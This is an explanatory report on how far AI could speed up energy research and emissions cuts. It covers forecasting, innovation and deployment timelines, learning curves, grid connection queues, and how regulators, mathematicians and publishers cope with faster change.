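AI models can also struggle with events more extreme than any in their training data. In a 2025 comparison, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model still beat leading AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Good forecasts may matter most for an electricity grid during such extremes.

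The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* describes accurate forecasts as essential for running energy systems. Their direct benefit to the climate is modest, however, because they mainly improve the use of existing equipment.

### Why climate projections are harder

A climate projection estimates how averages and extremes will change as greenhouse gases accumulate, rather than the weather on a particular day. The atmosphere of 2060 will probably hold more carbon dioxide than at any time in the training data, so a model trained only on past weather has to extrapolate. Models based on the laws of physics have an advantage because those laws will still apply.

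Errors also have more time to build up. A model that works in six-hour steps needs about 73,000 of them to cover fifty years. If it creates a little extra heat or water at each step, the error may not matter after ten days but could ruin the result after decades. Physics models have errors too, especially in how they represent clouds, but their designers can make them conserve energy and water.

Climate projections are also harder to check than weather forecasts. A weather service that issues a forecast every day can check its forecasts against the actual weather 365 times a year, but nobody can check a projection for 2060 that way until 2060. Researchers can test a model against past climate, but good global satellite records cover less than fifty years and only one path of warming. If a model has trained on most of those records, little is left for a fair test.

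One solution is to combine the two approaches. Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, uses physics to calculate large-scale air movements and learns smaller processes, such as cloud formation, from data. It tracked global temperature over several decades when researchers supplied the sea temperatures, but its developers said it could not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Other researchers train AI to imitate a full physics model, which lets them run many more scenarios with much less computing power. These imitations copy the original model's errors, so they are better for exploring its predictions than for testing them.

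### The Genesis Mission

The US government is trying to speed up many of these fields at once. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to build a shared platform of AI models, supercomputers and scientific data for researchers. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That would require research productivity to grow by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity had been halving every 13 years across the US economy.

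The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced an initial investment of more than $320 million. In March 2026 the department invited proposals for another $293 million. It received more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*, and chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. The largest will spend $60 million over three years using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply, according to the US Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

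On 8 October the US Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total and six smaller ones, bringing its Genesis Mission to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Several of the new awards concern energy. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, or detailed computer model, of its SPARC fusion device to simulate and improve how it runs. A team at the University of California, Irvine, will use AI to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal power, and one at the University of Illinois will look for more efficient ways to extract rare-earth elements. Other awards went to particle physics, RNA and computer chips.

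SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will lead a project that connects AI directly to experiments on catalysts for energy and chemical production (SLAC, 2026). This could address the weakness of GNoME and similar searches, because the AI would get laboratory results as it worked.

Most of the projects are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge the programme by its discoveries. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, has cited a simulation of the electricity grid that runs 1,000 times faster with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* page, which summarises a Bloomberg report. If it is accurate enough, such a simulation could shorten the studies that new power plants need before they can connect to the grid, though not the time needed to build the lines.

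### Where research is moving faster

The strongest evidence that AI has sped up progress comes from weather forecasting. AI models went from research papers to daily use at major weather services in about two years. They are more accurate than conventional models on most measures and cost much less to run. Conditions were unusually good because researchers had decades of consistent data, forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days, and a weather service can adopt a new model without building a factory.

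AI has given fusion better control systems, but nobody has shown that they bring a power plant closer. In materials research, AI has greatly increased the number of candidates, and robots have increased the number of samples a laboratory can make. Neither increase is yet good evidence that useful materials arrive sooner. Now that MIT has disowned the Toner-Rodgers study, no reliable measurement shows such a gain in an industrial materials laboratory.

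Energy companies and inventors have also been slow to adopt AI. The IEA finds that only about 1% of energy patents mention AI as part of the invention, and the share is similar for fossil fuels and clean energy. About 2.3% of energy start-ups have a product or service based on AI, compared with 7% in life sciences and 4.3% in agriculture. The patent data end in 2022, before most of the systems described here existed, so the current share could be much higher. Patents also don't have to mention AI that helped an inventor find a material.

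The IEA thinks many energy problems suit AI. Researchers have made fewer than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could lead to cheaper, more compact solar panels. AI could help them choose which to make next, but a solar panel also has to survive decades of heat, moisture and sunlight. Laboratories can age panels faster under harsher conditions, though they still have to check that the results match what happens outdoors.

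## How long a discovery takes to cut emissions

A solar material that passes its ageing tests still needs a prototype, a factory and customers before it can reduce emissions. For most energy technologies, these steps have taken decades.

### From invention to mass use

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) traces ten energy technologies, from the internal combustion engine to the lithium-ion battery. On average, they took more than 30 years to go from invention to a first commercial product, then more than 20 years to reach the mass market. The IEA dates invention from the first version that resembles the modern one, and counts a technology as mass-market once it has 20% of an early market, such as Germany for solar panels. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's AI, took 35 years to go from prototype to first commercial use.

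Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found shorter times in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, which covers 13 innovations, including televisions, cash machines and power stations. The median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years, where widespread use means 20% of the peak number of units in service or peak installed capacity. The four ways of generating electricity took longer, between 39 and 55 years, perhaps because power stations last for decades and owners are slow to replace them.

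Even these figures are probably too optimistic for a typical invention, because Gross and colleagues studied only innovations that succeeded. For technologies that are still growing, they also had to treat current use as the peak, so the date of widespread use will move later as the market grows. But some delays had little to do with technology. European rules restricted gas-fired power stations from 1975 to 1990, and after those rules ended, efficient gas turbines took only five years to reach widespread use in the UK.

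The table combines dates from the IEA and from Gross and colleagues.

| Stage | Solar panels | Lithium-ion batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1954 | 1977 or 1979 |
| First commercial use | 1991, on the German grid | 1991, in consumer products |
| Widespread use in the first market | 2009 | 2006 |
| Significant use in the world's energy system | 2024, about 6% of electricity | About 2021, when electric cars reached 5% of the car market |

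Scientists had known since the 1870s that light can produce a current in selenium. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954 and a year later used a solar panel to power telephone lines in Georgia. For decades afterward, solar electricity remained too expensive for most uses. The first large plants came in the 1980s, though Gross and colleagues date the commercial market from 1991.

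Lithium-ion batteries reached customers sooner because some buyers could pay a high price for them. According to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation*, the batteries grew out of research on storing renewable electricity but were used first in portable electronics, and later in cars and grids. Even in 2010 they cost nearly $1,300 per kilowatt-hour, or about $78,000 for a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery. By 2024 the price had fallen to $115 per kilowatt-hour, or about $6,900 for the same battery.

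### Delays that research can shorten

AI could help most with choosing materials and designing products, but it could also shorten some of the development that follows. Engineers can use digital twins to find faults in a design before they pay for a first plant, which matters most for large, expensive projects such as carbon capture. A battery factory can produce up to 10 billion data points a day, and AI could search them for the causes of faults when the factory switches to a new chemistry. According to the IEA, Mitra Chem, which develops battery materials with AI, has raised $80 million on the promise of cutting the time from laboratory to production by more than 90%. The IEA doesn't report that the company has achieved this.

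Some technologies need long tests in the field. Fervo Energy, a US company, drills into hot rock, fractures it and pumps water through the cracks to collect heat. Its demonstration plant has generated three megawatts since late 2023, and it expects to have the first 100 megawatts of a much larger plant running by early 2027. Jefferson Tester, an engineer at Cornell University, says in *These 4 bold projects could actually change our clean-energy future* (Bartels, Vergano and colleagues, 2026) that Fervo still has to show that its method works over a sustained period. "The proof will come only with what you find out in the field," he says. A simulation could help Fervo decide where to drill, but it can't show investors how much heat the rock will still supply in ten years.

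### Delays that research cannot shorten

A company with a finished product still needs factories to make it and finance to build them. A power project also needs land, permits, equipment, a buyer for its electricity and a connection to the grid. According to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), the typical US project completed in 2008 took 22 months from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation. The typical time rose to 36 months for projects completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024.

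At the end of 2025, 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of US generation and storage were waiting for a grid connection, according to July 2026 figures from Berkeley Lab reported by the American Public Power Association. The median project that signed a connection agreement that year had waited well over three years for it. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers had applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

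The wait was less than two years in 2008, so it isn't a fixed technical limit. US regulators ordered changes to the process in 2023, and the median wait for completed projects fell from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 years in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Unsuccessful projects also leave sooner, after a median of 21 months in the queue for those withdrawn in the first half of 2026, compared with 40 months in 2024.

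AI can also help projects connect to the grid sooner, even though a lack of discoveries isn't what delays them. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including data centres and other large electricity users, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). Many grid operators are adopting AI software to speed up their connection studies, and the IEA estimates that AI could free up to 175 GW of transmission capacity in existing lines. But technology won't be enough without better rules. The IEA estimates that new grid equipment and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of the waiting projects in the near term. It also thinks annual grid investment must rise by 50% by 2030.

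Replacing existing equipment adds another delay. Electric cars made up about a quarter of new car sales in 2025, but most cars on the road had been sold in earlier years. If cars last 16 years and their total number stays constant, replacing half of the fleet would take eight years even if every new car were electric from tomorrow. Power stations last longer, so replacing them takes longer unless their owners close them early.

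### Learning by doing

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Workers become more efficient, factories get larger, and engineers find ways to waste less material. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright discovered that each doubling of cumulative production tends to reduce costs by the same percentage, a pattern that Our World in Data calls Wright's law. It can be written as

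C = C0 · (X/X0)^(−b)

C is the cost of a unit once cumulative production has reached X, and C0 is the unit cost at cumulative production X0. The exponent b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. Using those round numbers, capacity doubled between 16 and 17 times, and the price fell by roughly 27% with each doubling. This assumes that price is proportional to capacity^(−b), where b is log(200)/log(100,000), or about 0.46, so each doubling multiplies the price by 2^(−0.46), or about 0.73.

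The *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (ITRPV, 2026), an annual report by solar manufacturers and researchers, puts the learning rate at 26% for 1976 to 2025. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives a lower figure from different data. The rate depends even more on the period chosen. An earlier edition of the roadmap gave 25.8% for 1976 to 2024 but 40.7% for 2006 to 2024, according to TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024*. Part of the recent fall in prices came from a glut, which can push prices down faster than the cost of making panels. By the end of 2025, factories could make 1,460 GW of panels a year, about twice the 706 GW that they shipped.

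Learning also slows when annual production stops growing. Manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 GW of panels by the end of 2025, and yearly shipments barely rose between 2024 and 2025. If shipments stay at 706 GW a year, the total will take four and a half years to double. Halving the current price of $0.09 per watt would take about 18 years at a learning rate of 26%, and about 34 years at 20%.

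### How much of the fall came from research

Wright's law links cost to production, but it doesn't show that production caused the whole fall. Research on solar cells continued throughout the same period. A more complete formula would include cumulative research, R:

C = C0 · (X/X0)^(−b) · (R/R0)^(−c)

If R doubled every time X doubled, a curve based on production alone would give an exponent of b + c. The solar figure of 0.46 could then mean that b is 0.40 and c is 0.06, or that b is 0.06 and c is 0.40, and the price chart would look the same. Most of the savings would have come from factories in the first case and from research in the second, where building more factories without the research would have achieved much less.

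The cost of solar electricity has fallen by more than 70% since 2010, which the IEA attributes to lower material use, better cells and large gains in factory productivity. Better cells come mainly from research, while productivity gains come more from scale and experience. Material savings come from both, because making thinner silicon wafers takes laboratory work and practice on the production line. The IEA doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed.

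How much AI could add depends on how much of a product's fall in price comes from research. Suppose that without AI, a product would fall from $100 to $50 over the next decade, with research and scale contributing equally. Each would multiply the price by about 0.71. If AI doubled the contribution of research, research's factor would apply twice and scale's once, and the price would fall to $35. With the same doubling, the price would be $44 if research were responsible for only a fifth of the original fall, and $29 if it were responsible for four fifths.

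Better cells alone can't keep solar panel prices falling at the historical rate. ITRPV projects that the efficiency of conventional silicon panels will rise from about 23.5% to as much as 26.3% over the next ten years. If each panel cost the same to make, this would reduce the cost per watt by up to about 11%, less than half the reduction that one doubling of production has typically brought.

Research may matter more for a new technology, which has to compete with products that are already cheap after decades of production experience. Suppose a new kind of solar panel starts at $0.30 per watt and its price falls 26% each time cumulative production doubles. Production would have to double four times before the panel matched today's price of $0.09, and somebody would have to pay the extra cost of the early panels. If researchers could lower the starting price to $0.16, two doublings would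 be enough. Conventional panels would also be getting cheaper in the meantime, so the new panel would actually have to fall below $0.09 to compete.

Energy analysts disagree about how AI will affect learning rates. The IEA projects a rate of 15% for electric car batteries, but some experts doubt that it can last for decades. Some analysts expect AI to keep such rates from falling, which would be valuable but would produce no visible acceleration. Others think AI could push rates well above today's projections.

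### What faster research does to a 50-year process

Suppose a technology needs 10 years of research, 20 of development and 20 of deployment. These round numbers are invented, but they match the IEA's averages of 30 years before commercialisation and 20 after. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up one stage after another.

| What AI speeds up | Research | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
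| Nothing | 10 years | 20 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Research, tenfold | 1 year | 20 years | 20 years | 41 years |
| Research tenfold, development twofold | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| Research tenfold, development and deployment twofold | 1 year | 10 years | 10 years | 21 years |

Making research ten times faster saves nine years, and even instant research would save only ten. Halving the development stage also saves ten years. If work began in 2027, the technology would reach mass use in 2068 with research ten times faster, in 2058 if development also took half as long, and in 2048 if deployment did too.

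Research continues after a product goes on sale, so faster research could also shorten deployment by making the product affordable sooner. The 41-year figure does not include any such benefit.

### How quickly technologies can spread

Deployment takes twenty years on average, but some technologies have spread much faster. Global solar generation grew from about 30 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to about 2,000 TWh in 2024, doubling about every 2.3 years. It rose by another 600 TWh in 2025, the largest structural increase in one year for any electricity technology, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Electric cars went from 0.01% of car sales in 2010 to about 25% in 2025. Energy-related emissions still rose by about 0.4% in 2025, because energy demand grew too.

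Historians of energy disagree about how quickly energy transitions normally happen. *How Long Will It Take* describes ten transitions that affected almost a billion people and took between 1 and 16 years, including the spread of nuclear power in France. *Historical energy transitions* finds that even the fastest change within a single sector took 30 years. The estimates differ partly because they use different starting points. Nuclear power spread through France in about a decade, but Gross and colleagues count 39 years because they start with its invention in 1941. The solar boom after 2010 likewise began more than half a century after Bell's silicon cell.

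Fast spread is therefore good evidence that deployment can take less than 20 years once a product is cheap and reliable, but weaker evidence about how quickly a new discovery can reach that point. Gross and colleagues also found that products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years from invention to widespread use, compared with 35.5 years for products that needed an entirely new market. A better battery that fits existing cars should therefore spread faster than a fuel that needs its own pipelines. But the study's sample is small, and some products for new markets, such as cash machines, spread quickly.

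### Robots that build

AI might also speed up construction if robots take over the building work, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They think robots could follow the same learning curve as solar panels. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* estimates that an economy in which robots build more robots would double roughly every year if labour were free, even under heavy regulation. At that rate, an energy source could grow from 30 to 2,000 TWh in about six years, instead of the 14 that solar took.

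This is the strongest challenge to forecasts based on past timelines, because people did most of the building in all those cases. But it depends on robots that don't yet exist. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots with that of "an extremely drunk person", though they expected rapid improvement.

Even if free robot labour could build a US power project in a week, the project would still need a grid connection, and in 2025 the typical developer took more than three years to get a signed connection agreement. Robots would make a bigger difference in places that approve projects quickly, and in the factories that make solar panels, batteries and grid equipment. Governments that wanted to benefit from faster construction would have good reason to shorten approvals.

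### What could matter by 2035

A discovery made in 2027 has eight years to affect emissions by 2035. If it needs a new US power plant that must wait five years for a grid connection, the developer has to apply by 2030. That leaves three years to turn a laboratory result into something a bank will finance. Of the 13 innovations that Gross and colleagues studied, the LCD television and the compact fluorescent light bulb went from invention to market the fastest, in five years each.

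New discoveries could still help cut emissions by 2035 if they improve equipment that companies already make or use. A new battery material, for example, would have to work in existing factories, and short tests would have to predict its lifetime well enough for carmakers to trust the material. Software could spread faster because grid operators can install it without replacing their power lines.

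AI could also help finish technologies that are already well advanced. Tandem solar cells add a second light-absorbing layer to silicon, and manufacturers expect to begin mass-producing them around 2027. The IEA also reports recent progress in sodium-ion batteries and new kinds of geothermal power. If durability or cost is holding one of these technologies back, solving that problem could cut emissions much sooner than inventing a replacement.

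### What could matter by 2050

New inventions could help cut emissions by 2050, but only if they are developed much faster than past ones were. Solar took 14 years to grow from 30 TWh a year to its 2024 output of about 2,000 TWh. To reach that output by 2050 at the same growth rate, a new power source would have to generate 30 TWh a year by 2036, about as much as four large nuclear reactors. Developers would have to invent it, test it and build the first plants within about ten years. If robots allowed output to double every year, it would not need to reach 30 TWh a year until 2044.

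Technologies that already have working plants could cut emissions sooner. Fervo has 500 megawatts of geothermal capacity under construction, which could generate about 4 TWh a year if it ran almost constantly. If this kind of geothermal power then grew as fast as solar has, it would reach 30 TWh a year in about seven years.

Cement and aviation have less time to adopt cleaner technology than the 2050 date suggests. According to the IEA, neither has a low-emission technology on sale at large scale, and companies keep their plants and aircraft for decades. A cement company that builds a conventional plant in 2040 will probably want to run it well beyond 2050. A cleaner process would have to be ready before the company commits to that plant, or be cheap enough to justify closing it early.

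## Whether institutions and people can adapt to faster change

A company that wants to build a new kind of cement plant or reactor needs regulators to approve it, investors to pay for it and neighbours to accept it. If AI greatly speeds up research, these people will face more decisions, about less familiar technology, in the same number of working hours.

### A century of decisions in ten years

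*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats uneven acceleration as the central problem. New technology can arrive faster while people still think, learn and hold elections at the old pace. If everything sped up tenfold, including people, the same events would happen sooner.

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's two thought experiments is the compressed century described earlier, in which the Second World War lasts about seven months and 30 newly independent states form within a single year. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and far riskier course.

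In the other version, technology advances at its historical pace, but people are awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. This is closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, because people slow down but technology doesn't. It probably exaggerates the difficulty, since people could drop less important decisions or hand some to AI.

Governments update their national climate pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before, each pledge would have to anticipate fifty years of progress at the old pace, and a four-year presidential term would span forty years of it.

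### Cultural lag, future shock and Collingridge's dilemma

The sociologist William Ogburn made a similar argument in *Social Change* (1922). He thought tools and machines usually change first, and laws and customs follow after a delay he called cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but most states didn't pass workers' compensation laws until after 1910. In the meantime, injured workers had to sue their employers under rules that judges had developed for small workshops. Ogburn documented this delay in detail, but he chose his own cases, and in this one the law eventually caught up.

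In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler claimed that too much change in too short a time makes people ill and confused. Part of his evidence was a study in which researchers gave about 3,000 US Navy sailors points for recent events such as a marriage, a new job or a death in the family. The 10% of sailors with the most points later had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the fewest. But the points measured personal upheaval, some of it painful, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of new technology.

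In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it to change it easily. His case studies included nuclear power and lead in petrol. Engines and refineries had come to rely on lead before most governments acted against it. Removing it was slow and expensive, but every country has now stopped selling leaded petrol for cars.

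None of the three studied a tenfold acceleration. They give good reason to expect rules to lag behind the technology they govern, but little help in predicting whether a much faster pace would only lengthen that delay or cause institutions to fail.

### Proofs that arrive faster than people can understand them

Mathematics is the first field where AI has produced important results faster than specialists can absorb them. This is a test of how a research community copes with faster change, but not of how a parliament or a safety regulator would.

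The mathematician Terence Tao describes the change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) explains that solving problems was always a stand-in for deeper goals. It was a fairly accurate stand-in while proofs were scarce, because solving a hard problem usually meant that somebody had understood something new. AI has weakened that connection, and Tao thinks that chasing solutions alone now harms the field. He adds that most frontier problems remain unsolved even with huge amounts of computing.

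Tao (2026) also published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They say a new idea becomes useful through years of talks, discussion and simplification, until students can learn it from a textbook. They say AI companies often rush to announce results without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work, but accept that AI could also deepen mathematical study. The signatories have a personal stake because they built their reputations partly on solving famous problems, but other mathematicians report the same difficulty.

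Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, compares AI-generated mathematics to software written with shortcuts that leave extra work for later. Current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. A proof can be correct and contain new ideas, yet take a great deal of tedious work to follow. Mathematicians get less credit for tidying up a discovery than for making one, so few have a reason to do the tidying.

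Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, concludes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest essay on Tao's blog, that the world needs more mathematicians. He imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year understanding one set of AI-generated ideas. At one set a year, a hundred groups could absorb only a hundred sets annually, even if AI produced thousands. Sahai answers the objection that AI will let fewer people do this work by arguing that deep understanding takes time and each person can do only so much.

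*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes how progress could stall even if AI becomes far better at mathematics than people. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says this is not a prediction and that he expects the profession to adapt. He starts from what is already happening. Papers in combinatorics have surged, and three groups proved the same conjecture in very similar ways at almost the same time, at least two of them with AI. Such duplication would lower λ in the idea production function. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because someone with an AI model could complete it from a few key ideas.

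The rest of Litt's story is speculation. If universities keep rewarding papers, the best career strategy may be to let AI choose conjectures, solve them and write several short papers a day that nobody reads. Litt also points to the falling number of questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help one another. He attributes much of the decline since early 2025 to AI, though the decline began earlier as people moved to other sites.

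Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) replies that AI will also learn to write explanations, pose problems and build theories. That would remove much of Cohn's objection, but the unreadable 250,000-page version of the Riemann proof shows how far AI still is from writing clear explanations. Even a perfect explanation takes time to learn. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, is more hopeful than Litt. He finds his colleagues' responses generally positive and notes that mathematics also changed profoundly in the nineteenth century.

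### More papers than reviewers can read

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the latest month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

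Volunteers check whether each paper meets arXiv's standards. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that a small share of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in a year, once by introducing a one-year ban for people who submit careless AI-written work. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap.

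Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap still lets one person submit 24 papers a year, and it does not limit the number of authors. Submissions might have been higher without it, and one month is too short to judge whether the average paper improved.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the flow of science now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people do. Rejected papers count towards arXiv's limit, so a productive scientist uses up a submission whenever a moderator turns a paper down. The quota is a crude filter because it holds back a third paper whether it is good or bad. But arXiv had no better filter ready, and having no limit would have made careful authors wait longer.

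Funders face the same problem. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. It introduced the limit after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round.

AI can also help authors find mistakes before others have to. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, presents figures from a search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. Many of his colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them.

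| Result of the search | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording not quite right, but the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure in the table represents only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, and a drop that large would happen by chance only about once in eighty samples. The papers may differ in other ways, however, and authors who check their drafts with AI will remove the errors AI can find but may leave subtler ones.

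Journals and universities could also change what they reward. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges them to decide now which kinds of work will stay valuable and to say so in job advertisements. A small journal can change its policy quickly, but a young mathematician has to satisfy many employers, so one journal's new policy will not change much until others follow.

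### Regulators and unfamiliar designs

Sahai's essay describes a thought experiment in which an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion plant based on principles nobody has used before, and robots stand ready to build it. Running constantly, the plant would generate about 8,800 TWh a year, more than four times the world's solar output in 2024. AI might prove mathematically that the design is safe, but a proof holds only within a model of the plant. Somebody still has to judge whether the model matches the real materials and what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down.

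Licensing is slow even for less exotic designs. The American company NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor cooled by ordinary water, as most existing reactors are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished certifying it in January 2023, and by then NuScale had designed a more powerful version. The commission approved that version in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. This suggests that regulators get much faster once they know a technology, which would help more with a series of similar reactors than with entirely new ones.

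Suppose a regulator can review two designs a year and AI raises the number of applications from two to ten a year. The backlog then grows by eight a year, so after five years a new applicant has 40 designs ahead of it and will wait 20 years. If AI also makes each review three times faster, the regulator can handle six a year, and the backlog still grows by four. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why faster reviews may not be enough if research speeds up more.

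Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects regulation to hold back the benefits of AI in medicine, energy and materials because governments designed it for a slower flow of products. His evidence comes from medicine, where a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. He predicts that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm that process. The argument remains conjecture for energy, because AI has not yet produced a comparable surge of new designs there.

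### Investors who expect something better

Faster progress can make investors wait. Suppose a power plant costs $1 billion and would earn $100 million a year for 20 years. If a cheaper rival appears after five years and cuts those earnings to $20 million a year, the plant earns $800 million over its life, $200 million less than it cost. Ignoring interest, the plant recovers its cost only if the rival takes at least seven and a half years to arrive. An investor who expects AI to deliver such a rival sooner would be wise not to build.

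Solar power is evidence against the fear that faster progress will discourage investment. Panel prices fell for half a century, so buyers could expect cheaper panels later, but people still bought more almost every year. A solar farm costs little to run, so its owner keeps selling electricity after better panels appear, often under a contract that fixes the price for years. Panel factories face more risk, because a new cell design could make much of their machinery worthless.

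Expensive plants that take many years to pay for themselves, such as reactors and steelworks, probably face the greatest risk of being undercut by a cheaper technology. Governments can reduce this risk for investors by guaranteeing a price, but taxpayers or customers then bear the loss if a cheaper technology arrives.

### Workers and regions

The speed of a transition affects how many people lose their jobs. In a hypothetical coal industry with 40,000 workers whose ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career, about 1,000 retire each year. Nobody has to leave early if the industry closes over 40 years, but if it closes over ten years, 10,000 retire and the other 30,000 need new work, many of them in the same towns at the same time.

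Research on trade shows that such losses can last. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the American regions most exposed to Chinese imports was still depressed in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010. Coal towns and oil regions may follow the same pattern because they also depend on a few employers. The idea that AI-driven research would cause closures on this scale is conjecture, and even a sudden discovery would take time to deploy.

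Amodei proposes several policies for people who lose work to AI, and governments could use them for energy workers too. One is wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they move to a job with a lower salary. It encourages workers to take a new job sooner, but it can't bring new employers to a town that has lost its only large one.

### Opposition to data centres

Communities can also stop construction of the data centres that AI depends on. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of US data centre projects blocked by local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion delayed. These totals use the values developers announced, and the delayed projects may have had other problems too.

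Amodei thinks much of the hostility to data centres reflects wider worries about AI and the economy. He says AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause, and that Anthropic has pledged to do so. As the head of a company that needs data centres, he has an interest in attributing opposition to something other than the data centres themselves. Residents also have direct reasons to object, including noise, water use and the gas plants that many developers want to build nearby. Compensation should satisfy people who mainly object to higher bills, so if opposition continues where companies pay in full, wider worries or other local complaints become more likely explanations.

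Blocking a data centre could help or hurt the climate. If the centre would run on gas, this prevents emissions directly. Blocking it might also slow useful research, though nobody knows what share of its computing would go to energy science. In some places the same grid connection could instead serve a factory or an electric steelworks.

### Past changes and the cost of delay

Societies have adapted to large changes before. In the United States, farming employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and about 2% a century later. Mathematicians have also adapted to faster research tools. Craven (2026) recalls in *Where will all the papers go?* that they once traced an author's work by searching printed indexes year by year, which computers made almost instant.

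Most of these changes took decades, which gave a new generation time to choose different work. The Covid-19 pandemic is a better example of speed. Regulators in several countries authorised vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, partly by reviewing results as they came in and letting companies run some steps at the same time. But governments did this for a few products in an emergency, with enormous budgets. Institutions can move much faster when they treat something as urgent, but it is unclear whether they could do so for hundreds of products at once.

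Caution can also do harm, because emissions accumulate during the delay. If a new technology would prevent 1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, a two-year review would add 2 billion tonnes. A bad accident could add more. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan took all of its reactors offline and Germany immediately closed eight. If an accident led countries to abandon the new technology for 20 years, emissions would be 20 billion tonnes higher. On emissions alone, the two-year review would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. Few reviews could reduce the risk that much for a solar panel. For Sahai's fusion plant, many people would want the review regardless of its effect on emissions, because of the direct danger to human life.

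### Whether AI advice removes the limit

AI could read applications, check calculations and warn officials about problems they missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions would still limit good decisions. How much AI helps depends on what people need before they can act on its advice.

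When people can quickly check an answer, as with a Lean proof or a weather forecast, they don't need to trust it much, and AI can remove most of the delay.

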